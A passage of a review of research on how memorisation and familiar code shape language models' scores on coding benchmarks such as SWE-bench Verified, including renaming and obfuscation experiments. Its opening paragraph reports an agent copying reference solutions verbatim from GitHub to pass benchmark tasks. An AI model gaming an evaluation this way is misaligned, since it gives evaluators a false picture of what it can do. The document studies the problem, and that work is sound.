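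A related experiment with agents gives a more direct idea of c. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that a leading model with internet access had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Giving zero credit for copied solutions would have removed all 351 successes, although only 114 seem to have depended on the copying. Looking up an answer is different from remembering it, and the model may have relied on its memory once GitHub was blocked. Still, it didn't need to look up the answer in about two thirds of these cases.

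### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 popular Python projects. An agent receives the bug report and the project's code, and tests check its fix. The projects had published their own fixes before the benchmark existed, so any model trained on recent versions of the projects could have learned from those fixes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. According to Meeus and colleagues, one reason was that leading models reproduced the reference fixes verbatim or nearly so. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives as another reason that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Unlike leaked fixes, faulty tests lower scores, but they can also make recall more valuable, because a model that remembers the published fix may satisfy a requirement missing from the task description.

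The same kind of faulty test can provide evidence against recall. One task in the original SWE-Bench Pro involved listing the applications on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report a name as `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`, because the published fix removed the ending. No model passed until Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions. In a group of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, there were 18 that no earlier model configuration had passed. Models that remembered the published fixes should have passed at least some of those 18. But the researchers found some of the 27 tasks by examining failures, so the group isn't typical of the whole benchmark.

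Earlier research had already raised doubts about SWE-bench Verified. According to Wu and colleagues, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) found that several leading models could often identify the file that needed fixing without any information about how the repository was organised. This doesn't prove that the models remembered the fix. Some bug reports name the faulty component, and a programmer who had used Django, one of the projects, for years could probably guess the right file too. Familiarity with a project helps an agent work on that project, but it won't help the agent find its way around a private repository.

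Wu and colleagues tried to identify which fixes had been in each model's training data and to measure the effect on scores. BenchChecker, their method, has two stages. It begins by testing whether the model trained on the project at all. It looks for words that occur repeatedly in the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from the code before them, then asks the model to supply those words. If the model gets k of n words right, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

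p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where P₀ is the success rate expected for an unfamiliar project. With a P₀ of 0.1, for example, a model that supplied 6 of 20 words correctly would have only about a 1% chance of doing so by luck. The calculation treats each word as an independent trial, which is only roughly true of words from the same project.

BenchChecker then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended. If so, the training data probably contained it. When Wu and colleagues tested the method on open models with known training data, it ranked leaked tasks above clean ones about 90% of the time.

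Wu and colleagues found evidence that every commercial model they analysed had trained on the SWE-bench projects. When they removed tasks with leaked fixes, the success rates of the top ten entries on the leaderboard fell by 5% to 12% of their original values. For tasks estimated to take a programmer one to four hours, the drop was 20% to 29%. They conclude that models rely more on memorisation as tasks get harder. But only 21 to 25 tasks of that length remained, so the drop was about two or three tasks per entry.

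The overall drop also overstates the effect of leakage, because the clean tasks were harder on average. The table below adjusts for this by weighting each model's success rate at each difficulty level on the full benchmark by the share of clean tasks at that level. It uses each model's best entry.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks, expected from difficulty | Clean tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
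| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.7% |

The difference between the last two columns is a rough estimate of how much leaked fixes added to the score. It is about 7 points for GPT-4, 11 for GPT-4o, 4 for GPT-5 and less than 2 for Doubao-Seed. This is a large share of GPT-4's score, which is low, but a small share of the 2025 models' scores, which are high.

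Wu and colleagues take the shrinking difference as a sign that newer models generalise better. The difference would also shrink if newer models had memorised the fixes for both groups of tasks. They may have trained on copies of SWE-bench, which has been public since 2023. Those copies would include fixes that the projects have since rewritten or removed, which BenchChecker would count as clean. OpenAI's finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes makes memorisation a serious possibility.

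Even so, success did not depend entirely on having the fix in the training data. All ten leading entries failed 30 tasks whose fixes were probably in their training data, most often because they looked for the bug in the wrong place. All ten also solved 61 tasks whose fixes had probably not yet been added to the projects' code when the training data ended.

### Comparing solutions with the published fix

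If agents succeed by recalling published fixes, their solutions should resemble those fixes. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) checked this on refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. It measured resemblance by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines two solutions share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. The score is 1 if the added lines are identical and 0 if the solutions share none.

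The average similarity between successful solutions and the published ones was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues interpret this as sharing a third to a half of the added lines, but the overlap is probably larger. For example, two three-line solutions with two lines in common have a similarity of 0.5, though they share two thirds of their lines. But refactoring often moves existing lines to a new place, so two programmers working independently would also add many of the same lines. On tasks that involved writing new tests, where there is less code to move, similarity to the reference solution was only 0.08 to 0.11.

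These averages make widespread copying unlikely, but they could hide a few exact copies among many original solutions. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual solutions from a benchmark of 60 bugs in open-source distributed systems, in which programs on several computers have to work together. Among the successful solutions, 155 shared at least one line with the published fix and could be compared with it by software. Of these, 5 contained that fix and 38 were equivalent but not identical to it.

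Without a comparison model, we can't tell how many of those 38 were functional memorisation. Yan and colleagues inspected the 53 solutions closest to the published fix and found that 47 came from just six bugs, each with so few natural ways to fix it that independent programmers would probably have written similar fixes. If success came from recall, it should be more common for older fixes and popular projects, which have had more opportunity to enter the training data. Yan and colleagues found that success was almost unrelated to either age or popularity, but the benchmark is small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

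Comparing finished solutions can also miss partial recall. An agent might remember which file contained a bug and then write an original fix. Its solution would differ from the published one, even though memory had helped with what may have been the hardest part of the task.

### Recalling the hidden tests

Benchmarks usually hide their tests from the agent, but the tests may also leak into training data. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

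Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer version of Terminal-Bench and found a smaller difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be a hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the models' reasoning in a way that led them to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

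One task asked for four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test used, although the instructions did not include them. The model could have guessed these, because textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices. In another task, on calculating radioactivity in food, the model had a physical reason to make an additional correction to its result, but decided against it because of an instruction that did not exist. The hidden test accepted the uncorrected answer.

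An automated judge identified the hidden rules, so some matches may be mistaken. A more capable model may also be better at guessing what a test will check. To distinguish recall from guessing, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that its instructions contradicted one of the hidden rules. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. If it had been guessing the rule from the instructions, it should have stopped following it after the edit.

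## What renaming, rewording and reordering do to short programs

Changing a question can reveal that a model has memorised the answer or, if it hasn't, how much it depends on conventional names and layout. Short functions are convenient for testing surface changes because researchers can alter one feature at a time and run the code to confirm that it still behaves the same way.

### One function, five changes

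This function counts the words that have more than a certain number of letters:

```python
def count_long(words, limit):
    """Count the words with more than limit letters."""
    total = 0
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Neutral renaming replaces the names with placeholders. The version below also leaves out the docstring (the description under the function's first line) because it would reveal the function's purpose.

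```python
def f0(v0, v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v0:
        if len(v3) > v1:
            v2 += 1
    return v2
```

A careful reader can still tell that the function counts items longer than some limit. But no reader, however skilled, can tell from the code that the items are words, since they could just as well be lists.

Misleading renaming puts false information in its place:

```python
def total_price(prices, discount):
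    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if len(price) > discount:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The code contradicts these names, because a price has no length and the loop adds 1 each time instead of the price. A reader who traces the steps can notice the conflict, but one who skims will probably think the function adds up prices.

The last version keeps the original names and makes three other changes:

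```python
def count_long(words, limit):
    """Find how many of the words have over limit letters."""
    total = 0
    if False:                 # dead code, which never runs
        total = len(words)
    for w in words:
        if limit < len(w):    # reordered comparison
            total += 1
    return total
```

None of these changes removes information, so if a model fails here, missing information can't be the reason. The dead code adds a distraction, the comparison is written in a less common order, and the docstring has the same meaning in different words.

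Automatic rewording is often less accurate. In one test, the task was to find all words "at least 4 characters long in a string", and a program that substituted synonyms changed "string" to "chain". This removed information, because "string" means a specific kind of data in programming and "chain" doesn't.

### Average and worst-case scores

That example comes from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the first broad benchmark of such changes. *ReCode* applied more than 30 kinds of change to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Some changes were as small as renaming a function from `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`. Given the first name, the 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen wrote a correct function for removing lowercase letters, but given the second, it wrote one that converted the text to lowercase.

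Wang and colleagues made five random versions of each problem for each kind of change, and a model got credit for a problem only if it solved every version. They called this measure Robust Pass. It uses the formula for pass@k, except that c counts only the attempts that succeeded on all the versions. The results below are for CodeGen on HumanEval and use a stricter standard, under which the model had to pass every version of every change in a category. In the last two rows, the prompt also contained the first half of a correct solution, and the changes were to that code.

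| What changed | Original | Every altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% |
| Code (variable names, dead code, order, loops) | 54.9% | 15.9% |
| Layout | 54.9% | 35.4% |

On MBPP, changes to the code lowered the same model's score from 57.1% to 3.8%. This worst-case score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, so it drops sharply even when each change does little harm. Six kinds of change to the code, with five versions each, make 30 versions of a problem. Suppose a model solves each version with a probability of 0.95, independently. Its average score would be 95%, but it would solve all 30 versions of only 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of problems. In practice, a model tends to solve or fail versions of a problem together, so the true gap is smaller, but the worst-case score still falls as researchers add versions.

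Changing a docstring can also help. CodeGen solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems with the original docstrings, and the published figures imply that it solved about 29 of the others with at least one altered docstring. It scores 13% if it must solve every altered version, 30% on the original wording, and about 48% if solving any version counts. Much of the drop from 30% to 13% comes from problems where the model's answer was so uncertain that small edits could make it right or wrong, and the original wording had no special advantage on those problems.

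Not all the altered prompts meant the same as the originals. Five people compared pairs of prompts, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. With dozens of versions per problem, a few faulty ones could account for many worst-case failures.

The worst-case score is the right one for someone who needs the model to work however a colleague phrases a request. Comparing the average score on altered versions with the score on the originals is a better way to find out whether unfamiliar form lowers accuracy.

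### Swapped names

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested a change that looks like renaming but goes further. They put a line at the top of a program that swaps two of Python's built-in functions, as in this example:

```python
sum, max = max, sum

def highest(scores):
    """Return the highest score."""
    return sum(scores)
```

After the first line, `sum` finds the largest number and `max` adds numbers up, so the odd-looking last line is correct and the usual `return max(scores)` is wrong. The researchers built 1,000 such examples from functions on GitHub and compared the probability that each model gave to the correct body and to the original one, which the swap had made wrong. Every model gave the original body the higher probability in every example. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, larger models favored it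 more strongly. Size made little difference in the CodeGen family, and the larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller.

Chat models had to pick the correct program from a pair. Anthropic's models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

Neutral renaming changes a name everywhere in the program, so each name still refers to one thing. The swap gives two familiar names new meanings that contradict nearly all the Python in the training data. The model then has to override what it has learned, which is harder than doing without a hint. This fits the Bayesian argument about common answers well, and it explains why a model that predicts ordinary Python better could do worse. But a model could fail this test and still handle names like `v0` and `v1` well. The models tested also predate those that reason at length before answering.

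### Predicting what a program returns

A model can work out a program's output from the complete code and an input without knowing what the program is for, so predicting output is a stricter test of reliance on names than most tasks. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 1,279 output-prediction questions from CRUXEval, which has short artificial functions all called `f`, and LiveCodeBench, which has human solutions to programming puzzles with meaningful function names. The table shows the average loss in percentage points when models answered directly, without working through the steps.

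| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral renaming | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Irrelevant code added | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of the above | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False messages in print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| A false but plausible hint about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Renaming lowered scores more than three times as much where the function names had been meaningful. That suggests models were using the names to guess the result, though the puzzle solutions are also longer and more likely to be in the training data. Rewriting conditions lowered scores by less than two points, even though a condition such as `not (a >= b)` is less common than `a < b` and takes an extra step to evaluate. Unfamiliar form alone therefore seems to have had little effect here. Irrelevant code lowered scores more, but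 it also gave the models more text to sort through.

On average, every kind of change lowered scores less when models worked step by step. The combined structural changes lowered scores by 25% of the original when models answered directly and by 15% when they wrote out their steps. False hints lowered scores by 20% and 6%, respectively. Telling models to ignore comments helped much less. When GPT-4o answered directly on the puzzle code with false comments, it scored 45.7% without the instruction and 45.9% with it.

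Models trained to reason at length did even better. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored between 93% and 100% on the original code and lost at most 1.75 points when all three structural changes were combined. They used more tokens to do this, with DeepSeek-R1's average on the puzzle code rising from 906 to 1,618.

Reasoning protected less reliably against false hints. At its high-effort setting, o3-mini's score on the puzzle code fell from 100% to about 72%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by less than one point. QwQ-32B was also mostly unaffected, but it produced over 32,000 tokens on 4 of 479 questions. On one of these, it found the right answer early, kept re-examining it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

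In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of names. They kept only programs with many branches and asked four models to work through each one step by step. The averages below are for 96 solutions to LiveCodeBench puzzles.

| Names | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds | 87% |
| Placeholders | 83% |
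| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 81% |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 76% |

Misleading names did the least harm, which is surprising if the models were relying on what names mean. When a model traces a program step by step, it mainly needs to keep the variables apart, and nearly identical names make that harder. These names again did the most harm on another set of 37 programs, which were more complex, but the other changes ranked differently.

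Renaming probably hurt performance partly by making it harder for models to recall memorized answers. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs to the puzzle programs, GPT-4o still gave the answer to the old input 13 times with the original names, but twice with misleading ones.

### Summarising, completing and translating code

Summaries depend on names far more, because a good summary explains what a program is for. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names. After renaming, the model described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across a set of Python classes, GPT-4o's summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them, as graded by GPT-4o itself. DeepSeek V3 dropped from 87.7 to 76.7. On competition solutions, GPT-4o lost only 3.3 points. Half the variable names in that code already had two characters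 or fewer, so renaming removed less information, and many of the algorithms are recognisable from their structure.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran several tasks under the same four naming conditions. They used the original names, similar names, placeholders, and names borrowed from an unrelated function. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Task and measure | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Borrowed |
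|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a description fits the code (accuracy) | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Completing a function (pass@1) | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Summarising (word overlap with a reference, out of 100) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |

Borrowed names did the most harm in every task. One function began by computing an average, the first step towards the mean absolute deviation. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers. With placeholder names, the same model completed it correctly.

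Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results for completing functions. Placeholders such as `var0` are less natural than synonyms, but they did less harm. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even scored slightly higher with placeholders (89.4%) than with the original names (86.2%). Shen and colleagues hypothesize that synonyms do more harm because they can suggest a slightly wrong meaning, while placeholders suggest almost none, but they didn't test this separately.

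Translation gives a model even more information, because the source program already specifies every step. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on translating short functions from four languages into Python. The source code was either plain or obfuscated, meaning a tool had made it hard to read without changing its behaviour. The tools renamed identifiers, inserted dead code, removed comments and spacing, or applied a learned transformation meant to disguise the code from language models.

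GPT-4.1 scored 92.9% on plain code and 90.0% on obfuscated code. Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 88.3% to 90.5%. Some weaker models lost more, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. But DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B rose from 53.9% to 67.2%, which would be surprising if models did best on code that resembles their training data. The problems come from HumanEval, so the models may have recognised some of them even after obfuscation. Still, the results for the strongest models are evidence against the idea that a capable model needs conventional names to follow a short program.

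These studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. Shen and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and others of similar age, which are well behind current models, and mostly asked for answers without extended reasoning. Their results show that it was common for such models to rely on names, but probably overstate the losses a developer would see now on a function of this size.

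### Lost information or lost familiarity

Neutral renaming makes code less informative, which would hurt even a reader who had never trained on anything. So if a model does worse after such renaming, the closeness view's explanation, that the code has become less like the training data, is not the only possible one.

*More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much information names carry by asking three models to restore them in obfuscated code from 51 Java projects. Even in the best setting, the models recovered the exact original only 16.4% of the time overall. This figure understates what they worked out, because a guess of `getResource` for `getURL` counts as a failure. But for most names, these models couldn't determine the programmer's choice from the code and its surroundings.

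People rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster, and others in which misleading landmarks in the code led programmers to misinterpret it at first. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which compares people and models on obfuscated code, reports that reasoning models tended to have trouble with the same tasks that people found hard. With misleading names, the models made more confident errors where a renamed identifier disrupted their predictions. The distance in meaning between the old and new names had little effect on accuracy by itself. Sharing a pattern of difficulty doesn't prove that people and models have trouble for the same reason, but it does mean that a drop in accuracy after renaming isn't proof of a weakness peculiar to machines.

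Researchers can separate the two explanations by using a task that doesn't require the names. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the nearby code determined it. For instance, `x = []` makes `x` a list whatever its name. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. So unfamiliar names did little harm when no needed information was lost. However, the test was easy, and only one name changed at a time, so the rest of the code still looked ordinary.

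They also tested whether false names do more than remove information. Each model saw a function and had to choose between its description and that of the function that had supplied the false names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 76.1% of the time with the false names. It evidently didn't need names to tell the descriptions apart, so the 23-point drop came from being misled.

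A third approach is to train models on the unfamiliar form and measure how much of the loss disappears. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to summarise code, using either ordinary programs or an equal mix of ordinary programs and programs with placeholders in place of names. CodeT5 scored 22.6 on ordinary code and 16.8 on code with placeholders after ordinary training, and 22.7 and 19.3 after mixed training. The models couldn't learn the test programs' missing names from the mixed training, so the improvement must have come from greater familiarity with code of that kind.

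For CodeT5, that improvement was 43% of the original loss, compared with 38% for CodeBERT and 49% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Lost familiarity therefore accounted for roughly two fifths of the loss at least, and more training might have recovered more. The rest could be due to missing information that no reader could recover. These models are small and the score only measures word overlap, so the proportions may not apply to leading models. Still, this is the clearest evidence among these studies that losing familiarity hurts performance separately from any loss of information.

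### Wrong names in rewritten code

A model can also understand a program and still repeat its misleading names. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a JavaScript program that simulates objects pushing one another apart. He named the repulsion force `attraction` and the damping, which slows movement, `amplification`. When the code was readable, Claude corrected names like these by following the signs in the formulas. But when he obfuscated the program and asked Claude to turn it back into readable code, both wrong names appeared in the result every time.

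In 15 of 17 runs, Claude's comments or explanation described the operation correctly alongside the wrong name. Rewording the prompt made no difference in 12 runs across four versions, three of which included an instruction to check the names. But when he asked for an implementation from scratch, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. A second program, which finds the shortest route between two points, gave similar results.

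These results are hard to explain as unfamiliarity. Claude kept even absurd names, such as `combustion` for repulsion, but replaced the names when all the borrowed terms came from engineering. The task is a more likely explanation. Someone who asks for the original source back may want the original names, right or wrong, and the names hidden in the code are the best evidence of what those were. Similarly, the coding agents copied insecure code that they could identify as faulty when asked. Guzmán Lorenzo worked alone, scored the comments himself without blinding, and used only two programs with a few runs per condition, so the pattern needs confirmation on other models.

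A developer with badly named code might instead ask a model to restore sensible names before giving it the real task. Wen and colleagues tried this, using the same model for both steps, and accuracy fell for six of the seven models. GPT-4.1 went from 90.0% on the obfuscated code to 86.8% on its own restored version. Restoration fixed 70% of the translations that obfuscation had broken and broke only 8% of those that had stayed correct, but far more had stayed correct. The restored code could also contain new bugs. In one Java program that added up an array, a model changed where the loop ended while restoring the names, so the total left out the last number.

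## What happens when a familiar repository or task is altered

Bad names do limited harm in a ten-line function because the model can see all the code. But an agent fixing a bug in a large project must first find the right code among thousands of files, and familiar names could help a great deal with that.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents depend on this familiarity. They used the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, many of whose fixes have leaked into training data, and changed how the projects looked while leaving the bugs in place. Their method, SchrodingerRepo, uses a random seed to vary these changes in each run, so a model is unlikely to have trained on the version it is given.

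### Four ways to disguise a repository

The mildest change is to reword the bug report. One language model rearranges and paraphrases the text and drops incidental details. A second model compares the result with the original and restores any missing requirement, and then an engineer reviews the reworded report.

Renaming goes much further. A program collects the names of the project's own classes, functions, variables, files and folders, leaving out names from Python or outside libraries. It splits each name into parts and replaces each part the same way everywhere. In Django, a Python framework for building websites, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing `Query` would contain `Ledger` instead. The new names keep the usual patterns of capitals and underscores.

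The files on disk keep their original names. A translator converts everything the agent reads into the new names, including the bug report, and converts its commands back. If `storage_engine` stands for the folder `db`, an agent that searches `storage_engine` for `LedgerSuite` is searching `db` for `QuerySet`. Renaming the files themselves could break the program, because Django builds some method names from pieces of text while it runs, and a tool that changed only complete names would miss those.

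Reordering shuffles the functions and classes in a file, and the methods in a class. Some definitions have to stay in order, since Python can't create a class before the class it inherits from, so the researchers map these dependencies and choose at random among the valid orders.

Finally, a coding agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form but preserves its behavior, including the bug. To save computation, Chen, Yang and colleagues reordered only the files that the published fix changes and rewrote only the code connected with that fix.

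The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten repository only if every test that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. The second condition screens out any rewrite that fixes the bug by accident. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random examples of each kind of change. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that 14 kinds of similar rewrite, each made at every possible place in three SWE-bench projects, did not change the outcome of any of about 43,000 tests.

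### Names matter more than wording

The table shows the share of the 500 tasks that each model solved. Scores for the altered versions are averages over three disguises per task.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names and paths replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
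| Code near the fix rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Together, the four changes lowered these models' scores by between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it was tested on only the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of leakage. To find these tasks, the researchers had given models fragments of each bug report, without access to the code, and checked whether their answers included details of the fix that weren't in the fragments. The changes should lower scores most on tasks like these, so the 14.4-point drop can't be taken as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

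Replacing the names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2. Wording may have mattered so little because an agent can check its understanding of an odd sentence against the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that agents rely on several kinds of familiar cue and not only on names. That fits GPT-5.4-mini, for which renaming accounts for 6.4 of the 11.2 points lost. It fits the other two models less well, since renaming alone accounts for 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT-5.1 lost and lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes combined. However, the comparison is uneven because renaming covered the whole repository, while reordering and rewriting affected only a few places.

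Renaming also removes information, as it did with short functions. `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries, so it would slow down even an engineer who had never heard of Django.

Disguising a project may also interfere with hidden tests. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded stages in the SWE-Milestone benchmark had a test that depended on a name or path the task description neither stated nor implied. Parts of a project with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. If some SWE-bench tests have the same fault, disguising the project would make the missing name harder to recall or guess, and the agent could fail even with a sound fix.

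Despite the disguises, DeepSeek kept 92% of its original score, GPT-5.1 81%, GPT-5.4-mini 76% and Gemini 75%. None of the four is among today's strongest models, so someone using a leading agent on an unfamiliar codebase may see smaller losses.

### The cost of exploring

The agents took far more actions on the disguised repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's average run grew from 11 actions to 20, GPT-5.1's from 20 to 33, Gemini's from 51 to 92 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 100. Input tokens rose even more steeply, by 136% to 255%.

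Most of the rise in tokens follows from the rise in actions. A simple agent rereads its whole session before each new action. If every action adds about the same amount of text, the total input over n actions is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, or roughly n²/2. GPT-5.1 took 61.5% more actions, and 1.615² is 2.61, which predicts 161% more input tokens and matches the measured increase. The prediction was too low for GPT-5.4-mini and too high for DeepSeek and Gemini. The extra tokens make the agent cost more to run, but they aren't separate evidence of confusion.

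Chen, Yang and colleagues sorted the actions of two models into six types. Four of these were forms of exploration: moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small experiments. Together they made up 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. Editing and testing made up the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents were disoriented. To judge that, we'd have to compare these percentages with the share of exploration in the original runs. If four fifths of an agent's actions are always exploration, it would produce the same percentages just by taking proportionally more actions of every type.

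One Django bug shows what the extra work can look like. If a Django field called `size` has a fixed list of choices, Django automatically creates a method called `get_size_display()` that returns a readable label. The trouble was that it did so even when the programmer had already written a method with that name. In simplified form, the fix is to check first:

```python
name = 'get_%s_display' % self.name

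setattr(cls, name, default_method)        # before

if not hasattr(cls, name):                # after
    setattr(cls, name, default_method)
```

In the original repository, the agent listed the files, searched `django/db/models` for the method's name and found the faulty line almost at once, finishing in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the same line was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` and the method's name began with `render`. The agent listed every Python file and searched both the source code and the tests. After finding the right place, it read tests and settings and reproduced the bug to check that the code did what it seemed to do. It submitted the same fix after 217 actions.

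This example is extreme, since runs grew on average by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.2. The agent may have remembered this particular bug, which is public, or it may just have been familiar with Django, and a disguise removes both advantages.

GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek spent nearly a third of its extra actions on small experiments with the running code. DeepSeek also kept more of its score, and did so again when the researchers asked 144 questions about three other projects. GPT-5.4-mini's score on those questions fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek took 43% more actions, and its score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4. Perhaps an agent can make up for lost familiarity by gathering more context, as the context view would predict, but DeepSeek was also the stronger model to begin with.

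Taking extra actions can cause an agent to fail if it reaches the action limit before finishing. Chen, Yang and colleagues stopped each run after 250 actions. DeepSeek averaged 100 on the disguised repositories, so some of its failures could be runs that needed more than 250.

Action counts can reveal difficulty that the pass rate hides, much as o1-preview used more tokens for a rare task that it still got right. But they also depend on a model's habits. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning cut a model's median run on DeepSWE from 150 steps to 98 with the same tasks and repositories. A count of 100 actions is therefore little evidence by itself of how unfamiliar a repository is. It is more useful to compare the same model's counts on two versions of one task, though even then the model may search longer just because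 the new names are less helpful.

### The control on newer tasks

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the disguises simply made the tasks harder by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model came out. It solved 17.27% of them in the original repositories and the same share in the disguised ones. It took 8% more actions in the disguised repositories, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified.

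This is the study's best evidence that familiarity helps. If bad names and shuffled files made debugging harder for anyone, they should have lowered the score on new tasks as well as old ones. A model that had memorised the old tasks, however, could lose that advantage only on those tasks.

But GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks (17.27%) in their original form. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguises lowered its score by 24%. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have been four or five tasks, or about 4 points. If 11 of the 110 tasks had a different result in the two conditions, some for better and some for worse, the margin of error on the change would be about 6 points either way, so a loss of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. The model also failed the other 91 tasks in their original form, so disguising those tasks couldn't lower its score.

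The difference in actions is stronger evidence because it draws on all 110 tasks, not just the solved ones. But the old and new tasks also differ in other ways. SWE-bench Verified draws on large projects, where losing a landmark may require more searching than in a small one. Actions rose most in widely used, long-standing repositories, which the researchers attribute to familiarity from training. Such repositories also tend to be large, so their size could explain some of the pattern.

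Some of the new tasks also come from older projects. A bug reported in March 2026 may be in years-old code that was in the model's training data. If knowing the project were the main advantage, renaming should have lowered the score somewhat on these tasks too. The unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the main advantage is memory of particular bugs and fixes. These results come from a single model, and a stronger one that solved 60 or 70 of the new tasks would provide a much better test.

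### Changing what the task requires

According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) alters either the requirements or the starting code of 89 of the tasks that programmers wrote specially for the DeepSWE benchmark. One change requires all filenames to be in lower case. Lo and Lo updated the reference solutions and tests to match, and found that small changes like this sharply lowered the scores of many agents.

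Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, using the same software to run both versions of the tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

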